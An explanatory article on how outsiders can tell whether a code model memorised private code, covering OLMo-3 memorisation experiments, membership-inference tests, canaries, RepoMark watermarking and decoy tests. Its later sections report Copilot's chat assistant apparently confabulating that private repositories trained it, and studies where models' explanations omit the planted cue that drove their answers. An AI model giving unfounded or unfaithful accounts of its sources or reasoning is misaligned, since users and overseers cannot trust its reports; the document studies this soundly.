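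For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, between 1.0% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the collection. The rate was highest in Rust and C and about half as high in Java and Go. It was 0.7% to 2.8% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 and 0.3% to 0.5% for StarCoder and CrystalCoder. If the payments company had 5,000 such functions in a model's training data, between 15 and 170 of them would meet the conditions at these rates. However, an outsider would have to guess each function's signature and usually some of the code before it.

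Comparing only the wording would miss most of these functions, but it can detect reproduced code that a behavioural test misses. For example, the exposed model reproduced a function for fetching book ratings from Goodreads almost word for word, with a BLEU score of 0.88. But it replaced the original's access key with a variable name, so the code failed every behavioural test.

Testing one Python function takes an agent about two minutes, so Meeus and colleagues also asked a language model to judge whether two functions do the same thing. The best judge found 68% of the functional matches and wrongly flagged 1% of the other functions. About 2% of the functions in their collection were matches, so out of 10,000 functions the judge would flag about 135 real matches and 98 false ones, and miss another 62 matches. An agent could check all the flagged functions in about eight hours, compared with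 more than 300 hours for the whole set.

### The commission rates of three cities

The study's clearest example is the function with fixed values for particular cities, which calculates a sales commission. The whole prompt was one line:

```python
def calculate_commission_rate(city: str, sales_volume: float) -> float:
```

The original function has commission rates for three Bulgarian cities, Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv. In Varna, the commission is 4.5% on sales of up to 500, 7.5% up to 1,000, 10% up to 10,000 and 13% above that. The reference model wrote a function for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston, with a single invented rate for each city. Its function's output did not match the original's in any of the test cases.

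The exposed model wrote a function for the three Bulgarian cities, with the same sales thresholds and the same four rates for Varna. It also reproduced the Plovdiv rates of 5.5%, 8%, 12% and 14.5%. But it organised the code differently. The original stores each threshold next to its rate and loops through the pairs, while the model listed only the rates and chose among them with a series of `if` statements. The BLEU score was 0.26, far below the cutoff for similar wording.

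The two functions' 80% agreement only just met the first condition, partly because the functions handle invalid input differently. For example, the original stops with an error if it doesn't recognise the city, while the generated version returns a rate of zero. A programmer would probably call that a bug, but it wouldn't matter to a competitor who wanted the commission rates.

The model can't plausibly have produced this match by inference. Even if there were only ten plausible commission rates and the model knew that rates rise with sales, there would be 210 ways to choose four rates for one city and 44,100 ways to choose them for two. The model would also have had to guess the thresholds and choose to write about Bulgaria. The prompt didn't hint at any of this, so the information must have come from the training data.

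However, the commission function may not have been any company's secret. *Complex Conditions*, a set of slides for a Bulgarian programming course, contains an exercise in which students write a function with fixed prices for coffee, beer and peanuts in the same three cities. The commission function could come from a similar exercise that many students solved and published. Meeus and colleagues found at least three other functions in the training data with very similar logic but different code, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

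Some of their other examples also look like exercises. One function decides whether a driver gets a speeding ticket and allows a speed 5 higher on the driver's birthday. Another checks whether a cashier can give change to everyone in a queue for $25 cinema tickets. The researchers used a model to select the functions and told it to reject coursework and programming puzzles, but some seem to have got through. A model that has memorised a popular exercise may be much less likely to memorise a rule that exists in only one company's repository.

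### How much repetition matters

The training data supports this suspicion. For OLMo-3's Python functions, Meeus and colleagues counted near-duplicates of two kinds: functions with similar wording, and functions with similar meaning but different wording. These are the average numbers for each original function:

| How the exposed model's version compared with the original | Similar wording | Similar meaning only |
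|---|---|---|
| Closely matched its wording | 4.8 | 54.7 |
| Matched only its behaviour | 0.9 | 83.2 |
| Matched neither | 0.2 | 13.8 |

Functions that were reproduced almost word for word tended to have near-copies in the data. Those reproduced only in behaviour had an average of 83 counterparts that did a similar job with different code. A model that sees one rule written in many ways seems to learn the rule without any particular wording, much as Liu and colleagues' models learned a text from thousands of imperfect copies. But the researchers didn't vary the number of duplicates, so this is a correlation, and logic that many people write may also be easier to learn for other reasons.

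Zhang and colleagues' method would give many of these functions a low score, because deleting one of 84 similar functions would hardly change what the model learned. Meeus and colleagues could detect the memorisation because their reference model predated the whole later stage of training, so it had not been trained on the similar functions in that stage either. This comparison is usually more useful to a company, since the payments company cares more about whether the model learned its rule at all than about which of several copies taught it.

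A private idiom may be more exposed than private logic because a macro recurs in many files, while a table of severity levels may appear only once. But a company can have more copies of its logic than it realises, because developers copy functions between projects and keep old versions.

Developers routinely remove duplicates from training data, but they usually find them by comparing the wording, which would leave most of the 83 relatives in place. Meeus and colleagues suggest also removing functions with similar meaning, although doing this too aggressively would delete many of the examples from which a model learns to program.

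They also tried to suppress 275 memorised Python functions after training, by teaching the larger OLMo-3 to avoid its memorised answers or to prefer different ones. Every method reduced the model's general usefulness to some extent. One version of the experiment required the model to write a valid alternative with different wording and behaviour. For 80 of the functions it never did, even when they made its choices much more random than usual. If the payments company repeated its request fifty times and got the same arbitrary rule in every answer, the function might be of this kind.

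### What the reference models had already seen

The reference models also reproduced some of the functions. Before the later stage of training, the larger OLMo-3 wrote up to 4.3% of them almost word for word, with the highest rate in Rust. Up to 6.3% behaved like the original, with the highest rate in C. These are not necessarily the rates at which a model can infer code it has never seen.

But the reference model had already seen some of the code. The Rust and C functions came from Stack-Edu, a public code collection also used in OLMo-3's earlier training, so for these functions the study measured the effect of seeing the code again. Their reference rates combine inference with earlier memorisation, and the study can't separate the two. StarCoder's reference model had also trained on the Python code that the exposed model later trained on for longer, which may partly explain why StarCoder's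 memorisation rate was so low.

CraneCode, the Python collection that contained the commission function, gives a cleaner comparison because its code was heavily rewritten after any version the model might have seen. Even so, the reference model's near-verbatim matches may include memorised code, since rewriting can leave some code almost unchanged.

Earlier exposure makes the reference model better at reproducing the functions, so the study could miss some memorisation. If a model had memorised a function during its main training and retained it, both versions would reproduce it. The function would then fail the third condition and count as something the model could produce anyway. The payments company would have the same problem if it compared two versions of a model and its code had already leaked into the older version's training data.

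Chance can push the results in the other direction. In C, the exposed model's version behaved like the original in 8.1% of the functions that the agents could test, compared with 6.3% for the reference model, a difference of 1.8 percentage points. Yet 3.4% of the functions counted as memorised, because the exposed model matched them and the reference model didn't. The reference model must therefore have matched at least another 1.6% that the exposed model missed.

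So each version reproduced some functions that the other did not, and the study's definition counts only one of these two groups. Some of the 3.4% may be variation that would have occurred between the two versions even if the later training had contained none of these functions. The exposed model may also have lost the ability to reproduce some functions. Zhang and colleagues' formula subtracts one average from the other, so functions that only the reference model reproduced would reduce the result. The imbalance was much clearer for near-verbatim matches in CraneCode, where the exposed model alone reproduced 0.5% of the functions and the reference model alone reproduced about 0.1%.

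### Memory or better programming

The later stage of training contained far more than the functions in the study, and it may have made OLMo-3 better at programming. If so, the exposed model could have worked out, rather than recalled, some functions that the reference model got wrong. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the apparent leakage. They tried to reduce the problem by leaving descriptions out of the prompts and by choosing functions with meaningful internal logic. They also argue that a faithful copy of such logic deserves attention even if the comparison is imperfect.

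This answer works well for the commission rates. Better programming skills would have helped the model write a tidier function, but they couldn't have supplied Varna's top rate of 13%. The same would be true of the payments company's severity levels or its 48-megabyte limit.

The argument is weaker for some of the other examples. One Go function is a rate limiter, which stops a program from handling too many requests at once. It uses a standard method in which each request uses up one unit of an allowance that refills over time. The exposed model reproduced the method correctly, while the reference model got the central step backwards and failed every test. However, any model that had become better at Go might have got that step right without having seen this function.

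In a Rust example, the two models wrote similar code for processing an MD5 hash, a short string calculated from a longer text. The reference model's code failed every test, partly because it called the hashing library in an outdated way. Learning the current version of that public library would have fixed this error, though the model also made others. This function counts the same as the commission rates under the three conditions, which measure whether the behaviour changed, not which information was needed to change it.

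A better control would be a third model that received the same amount of similar training without the functions in question. Giagnorio and colleagues made a similar comparison between training on an organisation's code and training on other code. If the third model also fixed the rate limiter, the likely explanation would be better programming skill. If it still invented rates for New York, the exposed model must have learned the Bulgarian rates from the code withheld from the third model.

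The payments company could run such a comparison on an open model by fine-tuning one copy on its repository and another on public C++. This would show which of the company's idioms a model can learn from the repository and which it can infer from public code. It wouldn't show whether a commercial model had trained on the repository, because only that model's developer has the training data and earlier versions needed for the same test.

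## Telling memory from inference from outside

The payments company can only send text to a commercial model and study what comes back. Researchers have built several tests that work this way, but most have trouble with code that a model could have predicted without having seen it.

The choice of test depends on how much of the model the company can see. Koohestani (2026), in *The Poisoned Chalice*, describes three levels of access. A tester with black-box access sees only the model's output, one with grey-box access also sees the probability of each token, and one with white-box access sees the weights as well. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has all three. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *RepoMark* that commercial services typically don't show users the underlying scores for each token. Researchers don't all use the labels the same way. *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs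 for Programming Education* (2026) calls its setting black-box, although its detector needs token probabilities.

### Testing whether a file looks familiar

Membership inference means estimating from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest version is the loss test, which assumes that a model finds text less surprising if it has trained on it. For a file x of T tokens, Koohestani calculates the loss as:

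ℓ(x) = −(1/(T − 1)) × Σ log p(next token, given all the tokens before it)

This is the average surprise per token. The tester picks a threshold and flags every file with a lower loss.

Any good model has a low loss on a file made up of a standard licence and common imports, whether or not it has seen that file. A model can have a high loss on a private file full of arbitrary constants even if it trained on that file. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to compare the loss with that of a reference model. Suppose both models have a loss of 0.2 on the licence file, but on the company's ledger code the reference model has a loss of 1.6 and the model under test has a loss of 1.1. The gap on the ledger code suggests that the model under test has seen it, but the same gap would appear without any exposure if the reference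 model were simply worse at C++.

*AST-PAC* (Koohestani, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called PAC, which needs no second model. PAC measures the gap between the log-probabilities of a file's most and least predictable tokens. It then makes five altered copies of the file by randomly swapping tokens, and subtracts their average gap from the original's. That average shows roughly what gap to expect from the same tokens in another order.

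Random swaps usually break a program's syntax, so the altered copies may be poor comparisons. The AST-PAC variant parses the file first and swaps only pieces of the same kind, such as two constants or two variable declarations.

The researchers used three groups of Java files: files from the models' training data, near-duplicates of those files, and other files. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen file from the first or second group scores higher than one from the third. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

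| Model | Loss test, training files | PAC, training files | Loss test, near-duplicates | PAC, near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellum-4B | 0.629 | 0.712 | 0.626 | 0.679 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 0.622 | 0.662 | 0.629 | 0.661 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 0.634 | 0.678 | 0.637 | 0.672 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.572 | 0.579 | 0.575 | 0.578 |

These are weak results. Koohestani's thesis also gives PAC's results at a fixed threshold. On Mellum, where it worked best, PAC caught 51% of the training files, and 73% of the files it flagged were training files. With equal numbers of training and non-training files, it must have flagged about 19% of the non-training files. If the payments company started from a 1% chance that its code was in the training data, one flagged file would raise that to about 2.7%, hardly more than a match on a conventional idiom would.

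The loss test and PAC both worked best on small and medium-sized files, and on files with a high share of letters and digits, which usually have many names and comments. On large files, the loss test's AUC for StarCoder2 fell to 0.522, while PAC's was 0.630. AST-PAC did better on large, complex files but worse on files with many names and comments, because its swaps changed too few of them. Private idioms consist largely of names, so PAC, though cruder, may suit them better than AST-PAC.

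### Familiar code that the model never saw

In the table, near-duplicates score almost as high as the training files. Koohestani and colleagues see this as an advantage for auditors, because light editing doesn't hide copied code. It is also a problem for the payments company, since the test could flag a file the model never saw if somebody else's similar file was in the training data. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that boilerplate and licence text can make two files similar, and that some of their "unseen" files may have been in the models' training data.

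Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag data that merely resembles the training data. They imagine an auditor who uses a test in court to show that a company trained a model on sensitive records. The company responds by running the same test on similar records it never used, and the test flags many of those too. They conclude that the tests can identify a memorised group of similar items but can't reliably distinguish which of them the model trained on.

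The size of modern training sets makes it harder to tell whether a model was trained on a given document. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons why tests for this perform poorly. A model trained only once on each document, among a vast number of others, may retain little trace of it. Documents inside and outside the training data also share so many phrases that they are hard to tell apart.

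Better reference models improve the tests. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that a strong test, calibrated with many specially trained reference models, can clearly beat guessing. But training even one such model is often too expensive for researchers, and the cheaper tests often do no better than chance. *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) points out that small substitute models often fail to capture the behaviour of large ones, so they aren't a reliable way to avoid the cost.

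An average score also hides false positives, the errors that matter most in an accusation. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should judge a test by how many training items it identifies while wrongly flagging at most about one in a thousand other items. Most earlier tests did poorly by that standard.

### Filling in the blanks

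A company that can see only a model's text output can use TraWiC, which Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) introduced in *Trained Without My Consent*. TraWiC removes one element at a time from a source file: a variable name, function name, class name, string, comment or docstring. The model then fills the gap using the code on both sides. A name must match exactly to count as a hit, but the other elements only have to be close. TraWiC passes the file's six hit rates to a classifier trained on files known to be inside or outside the training data.

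To test `LDG_RETURN_IF_ERROR` this way, the payments company would have to remove every occurrence of the macro from the file so the model couldn't copy one.

Majdinasab and colleagues first tested TraWiC on SantaCoder, a small open model whose training data is public. TraWiC recognised 89.1% of the files the model had trained on, but also flagged 28.4% of the files it had not. Overall, TraWiC classified 83.9% of files correctly, though the paper's abstract presents this figure as the share of training files detected. The scores imply that about 70% of the test files were in the training data, so a classifier that labelled every file as training data would have been right about that often.

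Some of the remaining advantage may have nothing to do with memory. SantaCoder's developers had dropped files in which comments made up less than 1% or more than 80% of the text, and the researchers used files that failed this filter as their examples of unseen code. A file with almost no comments can't produce many comment hits, so the classifier could have learned to recognise files with very few or very many comments. In *SoK*, a review of membership tests, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) found differences of this kind in all six datasets they examined, using a simple classifier that looked only at the words in each document, without a language model.

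The tests on Llama-2 and Mistral avoided the comment filter. Majdinasab and colleagues collected Python projects published after both models' release, fine-tuned the models on about half of them, and held out the rest. TraWiC recognised 84.2% of the training files for Llama-2 and 88.4% for Mistral, and wrongly flagged 18.5% and 15.1% of the held-out files. However, the models were fine-tuned on the data three times, in the same fill-in-the-blank format as the test. Detecting a company's file would probably be much harder if a commercial model had been trained on it once, among billions of others.

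TraWiC can also classify a whole project by counting how many of its files the classifier flags. With one setting for SantaCoder, it recognised 99.2% of the projects in the training data but correctly identified only 2.9% of the others as absent. Majdinasab and colleagues don't consider this alarming, because a project can have some files in the training data and others outside it. But a company that wants to know whether its code leaked would learn almost nothing from this test, because it flags nearly every project.

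Changing the names and comments also weakens the test. When the researchers discarded half of SantaCoder's hits at random to imitate training on code altered this way, TraWiC identified 77.6% of the training files and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the others.

To use TraWiC on a commercial model, the payments company would need examples of code the model had trained on and code it had not. It could use famous public projects for the first group and its own newest code for the second. But the classifier might then learn to distinguish famous code from obscure code. In that case, it would classify the company's older files as unseen whether or not they had leaked.

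### Altering the prompt

The test that Djiré and colleagues used looks for a sudden drop in performance as a prompt changes. They made five increasingly altered versions of each prompt. If the prompt was a description in English, they paraphrased it. If it was code, they gave more and more of the variables random names, which doesn't change what the code does. They asked for three answers to each version and averaged the scores. If m(j) is the average score at alteration level j, then:

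sensitivity = the largest value of m(j) − m(j + 1)

Suppose one model's scores on a task are 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.30 as the prompt changes, while another's fall from 0.90 to 0.30 in steps of 0.12. Both lose 0.60 in total, but the first has a sensitivity of 0.50 and the second 0.12. According to their theory, the first model is more likely to have memorised the answer.

Djiré and colleagues tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. Most models scored below 0.4 on most benchmarks for writing code, and below 0.3 on summarising it. Scores for writing tests were higher, typically between 0.4 and 0.7.

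Sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a popular collection of real Java bugs, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on the other bug-repair benchmarks. On CVEFixes, a collection of security patches, it was below 0.1 for every model, while it was between 0.4 and 0.8 on most of the other security benchmarks. Many researchers suspect that models have memorised both collections, but Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns from them instead.

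But they also suggest that a model that has seen many slightly different copies of the same code may tolerate small changes to it, so heavily memorised code could get a low score. In that case, the low figures for Defects4J and CVEFixes would not rule out memorisation. The study changed code only by renaming variables, which may have been too mild to disturb some memorised answers.

A high score is also ambiguous, because it can reflect a gap in the model's knowledge, as Djiré and colleagues acknowledge. The highest score for writing code was about 0.8, for StarCoder on APPS, a set of programming problems. Djiré and colleagues list APPS in StarCoder's training data, so this score fits what they know. But they also list CodeContest, another of their benchmarks, where StarCoder's score didn't stand out in the same way.

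The test is particularly weak on private idioms. An unexposed model could infer `ldg_gz_open` from a visible `ldg_db_open`. If a tester renames the visible function to `qxv_17`, the model loses the pattern and its performance may collapse at once, just as if it had memorised the answer. The payments company would have to keep the names that show the convention and change other parts of the prompt. Even then, an exposed model that had seen the macro in forty files might perform just as well.

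### Why a false-alarm rate is hard to establish

To interpret any of these tests, the payments company would need to know how often a model that had never seen its code would produce the same result. Measuring this rate directly would mean retraining the model without the code. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that outsiders can't establish the rate for ordinary text and a large commercial model.

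Testers often estimate the rate from code written after the model finished training. But newer code uses newer libraries and may come from different projects, so the model could assign it lower probability for those reasons alone.

Even perfectly matched comparison files may not reveal how often a test gives false alarms on a particular file. Suppose that half of all unexposed models assign high probability to that file, and none do so for any other file. A tester who tries the other files will see no false alarms, although the chance of a false alarm on that one is 50%.

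Zhang and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the owner picked the text at random from a known list before the developer collected any data. If a model has had no contact with the choice, its ranking of the list doesn't depend on which item the owner picked. For a list of N items, the chance that such a model ranks the chosen item among its top k is therefore at most k/N, however it ranks the items.

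They apply similar reasoning to code that a model actually produces. If a tester tries P prompts and U different answers are about equally plausible, a model that never saw the code has roughly a P/U chance, at most, of producing the right answer. For the company's table of severity levels, U is about 16.8 million. The chance that 50 requests in an empty chat would produce the correct table by luck is about one in 336,000, provided the real levels were no more plausible than the others.

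### Canaries and the exposure score

A canary is a random string planted in training data to reveal copying. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed how to detect whether a model has memorized a canary even if it never writes it out. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to the training data of a small language model, then calculated the probability the model assigned to that sentence with every possible nine-digit number. The planted number ranked first, about 15 times as probable as the next one, 281265117, which differs by one digit.

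They compared the number only with others of the same form because a sentence's probability on its own is weak evidence that a model memorized it. Any decent model of English assigns a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if it trained on only the second phrase.

Their exposure score turns the ranking into bits:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true string)

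With 2³⁰ (about a billion) candidates, a string that ranks first scores 30 bits, one that ranks 1,024th scores 20, and one in the middle of the list scores 1. If the owner chose the string at random, the chance that a model that never saw it gives it at least e bits is at most 1 in 2ᵉ. A score of 10 or more would happen by luck about once in a thousand tests.

Carlini and colleagues also estimated exposure from a random sample of alternatives, so the tester doesn't have to score a billion strings. However, a sample of 1,000 can't directly show much more than 10 bits of exposure.

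A string can rank high and still not appear in the model's output. In the nine-digit experiment, the planted number began with 2, but the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a model that always picked the most probable digit would have got the first digit wrong. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses the exposure score to study fine-tuning, separately measures whether the model writes the secret out. If the payments company can't see probabilities, it can type the first part of its canary and check whether the model completes it.

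A canary may leave no trace in a model. Carlini and colleagues planted some in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for finishing sentences in emails, which they trained on about a billion sequences. A canary that appeared only once had negligible exposure, and one that appeared 10,000 times had an exposure of only 10 bits. A small translation model trained on 100,000 pairs of sentences completely memorised a canary after four appearances. These models are far smaller than current ones, so the counts won't carry over, but a model trained on a huge dataset could easily fail to memorise a single canary in one private file.

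Code that has already leaked may contain natural canaries, such as an automatically generated identifier in an old test file or an access key that the company has since cancelled. Both were random from the start, so the company could rank either against fresh random strings of the same form. It would first need to check that the string never appeared in public logs or documentation.

### Choosing names by lottery

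RepoMark, a system by Qu and colleagues, hides its marks in ordinary variable names because developers can easily spot and remove a random string in a comment. It picks a local variable whose name is hard to predict and uses a separate code model to list other names that would be about equally likely there. It then chooses one of these at random, renames the variable throughout the file, and keeps the rest of the list private. In one example, `task` becomes `thread`.

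To test a model later, the owner ranks the chosen name against the others on its list. A single rank is weak evidence, so RepoMark adds up the ranks of all the renamed variables. Suppose the payments company had renamed 20 variables, each from a list of 100 names. A model that had never seen the code would give the chosen names an average rank of about 50. An average of 40 or better would happen by chance about 5% of the time, and an average of 30 or better less than once in a thousand tests.

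Qu and colleagues trained several small code models on collections that included marked projects. With the chance of a false accusation limited to 5%, RepoMark detected more than 90% of the marked projects and the best earlier method detected about 54%. The loss test detected 2.5%, which is no better than flagging projects at random.

RepoMark needs the model's token probabilities, though Qu and colleagues suggest that a court could order a developer to supply them. RepoMark also has to be in place before the code leaks. The payments company could start now by choosing at random whenever several names for a new variable would work equally well.

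### A decoy test for existing names

For names that already exist, the company would have to invent the alternatives afterwards. The following test is hypothetical, and no study has used it in this form.

The company picks five internal names before looking at any of the model's answers. It hides each one among 99 decoys that follow the same convention. For `settlement_batch_reconcile`, the decoys might include `settlement_batch_balance`, `settlement_group_match` and `ledger_batch_reconcile`. It then gives the model a prompt that contains none of the real names and ranks the 100 candidates by their probability as the next piece of text.

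If an unexposed model has no reason to prefer the real name, it will rank that name first 1% of the time. With five independent names, it would rank all five first once in 10¹⁰ tests, and three or more first about once in 100,000 tests. It would rank just one first about 5% of the time, so a single first place would be unremarkable.

Without token probabilities, the company could show the model the 100 candidates and ask which one best fits the code, shuffling the list each time so that a preference for early items doesn't affect the result. It could also count how often each name appears in repeated answers, but this would miss most of the names worth testing, because a name that carries 20 bits of information would appear only about once in a million answers.

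The calculation fails if the real names are more natural than the decoys, and they often will be. A programmer chose `settlement_batch_reconcile` because it described the job well, while someone inventing 99 alternatives soon runs out of good ones. If an unexposed model ranked each real name first 40% of the time, it would rank all five first about 1% of the time, 100 million times as often as the calculation suggests. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts, because the final version is likely to be better written.

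The names may also not be independent. If four of the five contain `settlement`, a model that gives that word a high probability has an advantage on all four. A longer name usually has a lower probability, so the decoys should split into about as many tokens as the real name.

A reference model can correct for natural names. The company runs the same test on a similar model that can't have trained on the code, perhaps because it was finished before anybody wrote the code. It then ranks the candidates by how much less surprising each is to the model under test. These invented figures show the surprise in bits for two real names, each with one of its decoys:

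| Candidate | Reference model | Model under test | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| `settlement_batch_reconcile` (real) | 6.6 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| `settlement_batch_balance` (decoy) | 7.4 | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| `ldg_pelican` (real) | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| `ldg_otter` (decoy) | 23 | 22 | 1 |

Both models assign a higher probability to `settlement_batch_reconcile` than to its decoy, but the name was easy to guess, and the model under test gives both names only slightly higher probabilities than the reference model does. Nothing about a payments company suggests `ldg_pelican`, the codename of an internal tool, and only the model under test assigns it a much higher probability than its decoy. Arbitrary names like this are therefore the best ones for the test.

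As in the OLMo-3 experiments, a model's better programming skill can look like memory, especially if the reference model is an older version of the model under test. The company could check for this by including some names it invented after both models were finished. If those names also rank near the top, the test is measuring programming skill.

Even a clear result would not show that the repository was in the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list that included Leo Osborne. A model that was not trained on the books would still rank Harry Potter above the other names, because its training data would include reviews and encyclopedia articles about him. Similarly, a model could have learned `ldg_pelican` from a conference talk, a job advertisement or a bug report.

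### Comparing the tests

| Test | What it needs | What a positive result shows | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss test or PAC | Token probabilities, and for some versions a reference model | The file is more familiar than expected | Flags common code and near-copies; weak on large files |
| Filling in blanks (TraWiC) | Text output, and files known to be inside or outside the training data | The model restores names and comments as it does for files it trained on | Flags predictable files; the known files may differ in other ways |
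| Altered prompts | Text output, many requests and a way to score the answers | Performance depends heavily on the exact prompt | Confuses memory with gaps in knowledge; may miss heavily repeated code |
| Canary | A random string in the code before the leak; token probabilities to measure exposure | The string reached the model | Rare strings may leave no trace |
| Names chosen by lottery (RepoMark) | Random renaming before the leak, saved alternatives and token probabilities | The model prefers the chosen names more than luck explains | Can't test code that leaked earlier |
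| Decoys with a reference model | Existing names, good decoys, a comparable unexposed model and preferably token probabilities | The model knows names that a similar model can't infer | Can't tell the repository from another source of the names; misses exposure if the names are easy to guess |

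## Asking the model how it knows

In February 2024, a developer asked GitHub Copilot's chat assistant about its training, and it replied that "GitHub's public and private repositories were a key part of the training set." The developer had always heard that Copilot learned from public code. The resulting blog post, *GitHub Copilot Training on Private Repositories*, includes the whole reply and ends with the question of whether GitHub did use private repositories.

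### What Copilot's answer could draw on

GitHub gave a different account. In 2021, it described Copilot's training data as billions of lines of public code. Its FAQ, as archived on 8 February 2024, lists the sources as publicly available text and code, including public repositories. When GitHub announced in 2026 that it would train on individual users' sessions, it said its first models had learned from publicly available data and hand-crafted code samples. It had begun using Microsoft employees' sessions only in the past year. GitHub still promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", a phrase it chose because Copilot must process private code while someone is working on it.

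An outsider can't verify this account, and GitHub has an obvious interest in people believing it. But GitHub has the training records, and customers could hold it to what it publishes. In the 2024 list, GitHub ruled out training on prompts from the Business plan, but told individual customers only that they could choose whether it kept their prompts and processed them further. Some private code might have reached a model through those prompts, though hardly enough to make private repositories a key part of the training set.

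The chat model had no training records. It could draw on patterns in its weights, any instructions GitHub had put in the prompt, and the context Copilot attached. According to the 2024 list, that context could include the open file, the selected code, summaries of related documents, error messages and general information about the workspace. None of these would normally reveal which repositories GitHub had trained on.

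The model may have reconstructed its reply from an old description of Copilot. In December 2022, GitHub had said that Copilot was powered by Codex, an OpenAI model trained on text and code from publicly available sources, including public repositories. The chat reply mentions Codex, public internet text and GitHub repositories in the same order. By February 2024, GitHub's answer about the training data no longer named Codex. The model may have added "and private" because "public and private repositories" is a stock phrase on a site that offers both. The reply also called Codex a descendant of GPT-3 and GPT-4, but OpenAI released Codex in 2021, two years before GPT-4.

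The claim about private repositories could still be true. But the model could easily have written the same sentence whether or not GitHub had used private code, so the sentence is very weak evidence.

### What training leaves in the weights

A model's statement about where its knowledge came from is a *provenance claim*. Most provenance claims about training have no record behind them, because ordinary training doesn't keep track of which document taught the model what. At each step, the training software takes a batch of text from many documents. For every weight, it calculates how the average prediction error would change if that weight increased slightly. Researchers call this set of figures the gradient. The software then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

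new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient of the batch

Training adjusts the model's weights slightly, many thousands of times, using different text. The final weights are the starting weights plus the sum of these changes. They don't show the individual changes, just as a bank balance without a ledger doesn't show who paid what into the account.

When an engineer asks where a macro came from, the model generates its reply like any other text. It has seen many plausible ways to finish a sentence that begins "I learned this from". If the ending it produces has no basis in how it actually learned the macro, the reply is a *confabulation*, a plausible but unfounded account presented as a report.

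*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on a document once leaves a detectable trace in a model. It repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and added one document from each of 7,814 pairs to the data. The documents in each pair were matched by subject and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which one to add. The published model, trained on otherwise identical data, served as the reference. Training on a document once made it more predictable on average, but the effect varied so much that it rarely showed whether a particular document had been in the training data.

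Collections were much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, a test with a 5% limit on false alarms had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. The payments company's repository might therefore leave a detectable trace even if no single file did. But Banaei and colleagues detected collections by comparing two models on matched documents, which a model answering a question in a chat can't do.

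### Sources the model can still read

A model's claim about where it got something has a better basis when the source is still in the prompt. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six models could tell words they had generated from words they had read. All six recognised every word they had generated, because it was still in context. With words they had read, one small model did no better than guessing, while Llama 3.3 70B was right 94% to 100% of the time. Most of the errors began when a model misread the word.

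*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) investigated what such a report depends on. The researchers gave four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is. If the document gave the capital as Tokyo, the models answered "Tokyo", because they had been told to trust a relevant document. If it was about snow, they answered "Paris" from memory. The researchers then asked the models whether the answer had come from the document or from their own knowledge. For nearly every combination of model and document, both the answer and the reported source were as expected in at least 92% of runs.

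As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each token, and later tokens draw on them. After a model had answered a question, but before asking it where the answer came from, Afendulev and colleagues removed or replaced the stored results for the document. None of the model's reports about the source changed. The researchers then replaced the stored results for the question and answer with those from a run with the same question and answer but a different document. Every report changed to match the other run. For example, a model that had answered "Paris" from memory now attributed the answer to the document, although its document was about snow.

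These reports were more than confabulation, since they depended on traces left while the model was answering. However, the traces may show only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. If the engineer's open file contained `LDG_RETURN_IF_ERROR`, a model that wrote the macro from memory might still name the file as its source. The other possible answer, "knowledge", covered everything in the training data, so no model had to say which document had taught it a fact such as the capital of France. Afendulev and colleagues also didn't measure how accurate such reports are in ordinary use.

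Citations to search results are useful because the engineer can open the page and check it, but the model may have already known the answer that the page supports. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that if a retrieved document was also in the training data, nobody can tell from the output alone whether the model read the text or recalled it.

A developer could also train a model to name its sources, for example by labelling each training document and rewarding the model for producing the right label. Its answers would deserve more trust once someone had measured how often they were correct. Copilot's references to public code come from a search for matching text, not from the model itself. In its 2021 study, GitHub observed that a person reciting a poem knows it is a quotation and that users would want to know when Copilot was quoting too, and it proposed a search of this kind.

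### Explanations that leave out the cause

A model may fail to credit a source even when the source is in the prompt. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave small open models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence saying that a domain expert had settled on a particular answer, which was always wrong. The three main models chose that answer about 22% of the time without the sentence and 64 to 68 percentage points more often with it, so the sentence caused most of those choices. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models, in a further prompt, why they had chosen that answer.

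For three of the four models tested, the explanations credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. The figure for the fourth, Qwen3-8B, was 6.4%, partly because it includes questions on which the model had resisted the expert's suggestion. Its explanations mentioned the expert in 16.7% of those cases, compared with 3.1% of the cases where it had followed the suggestion.

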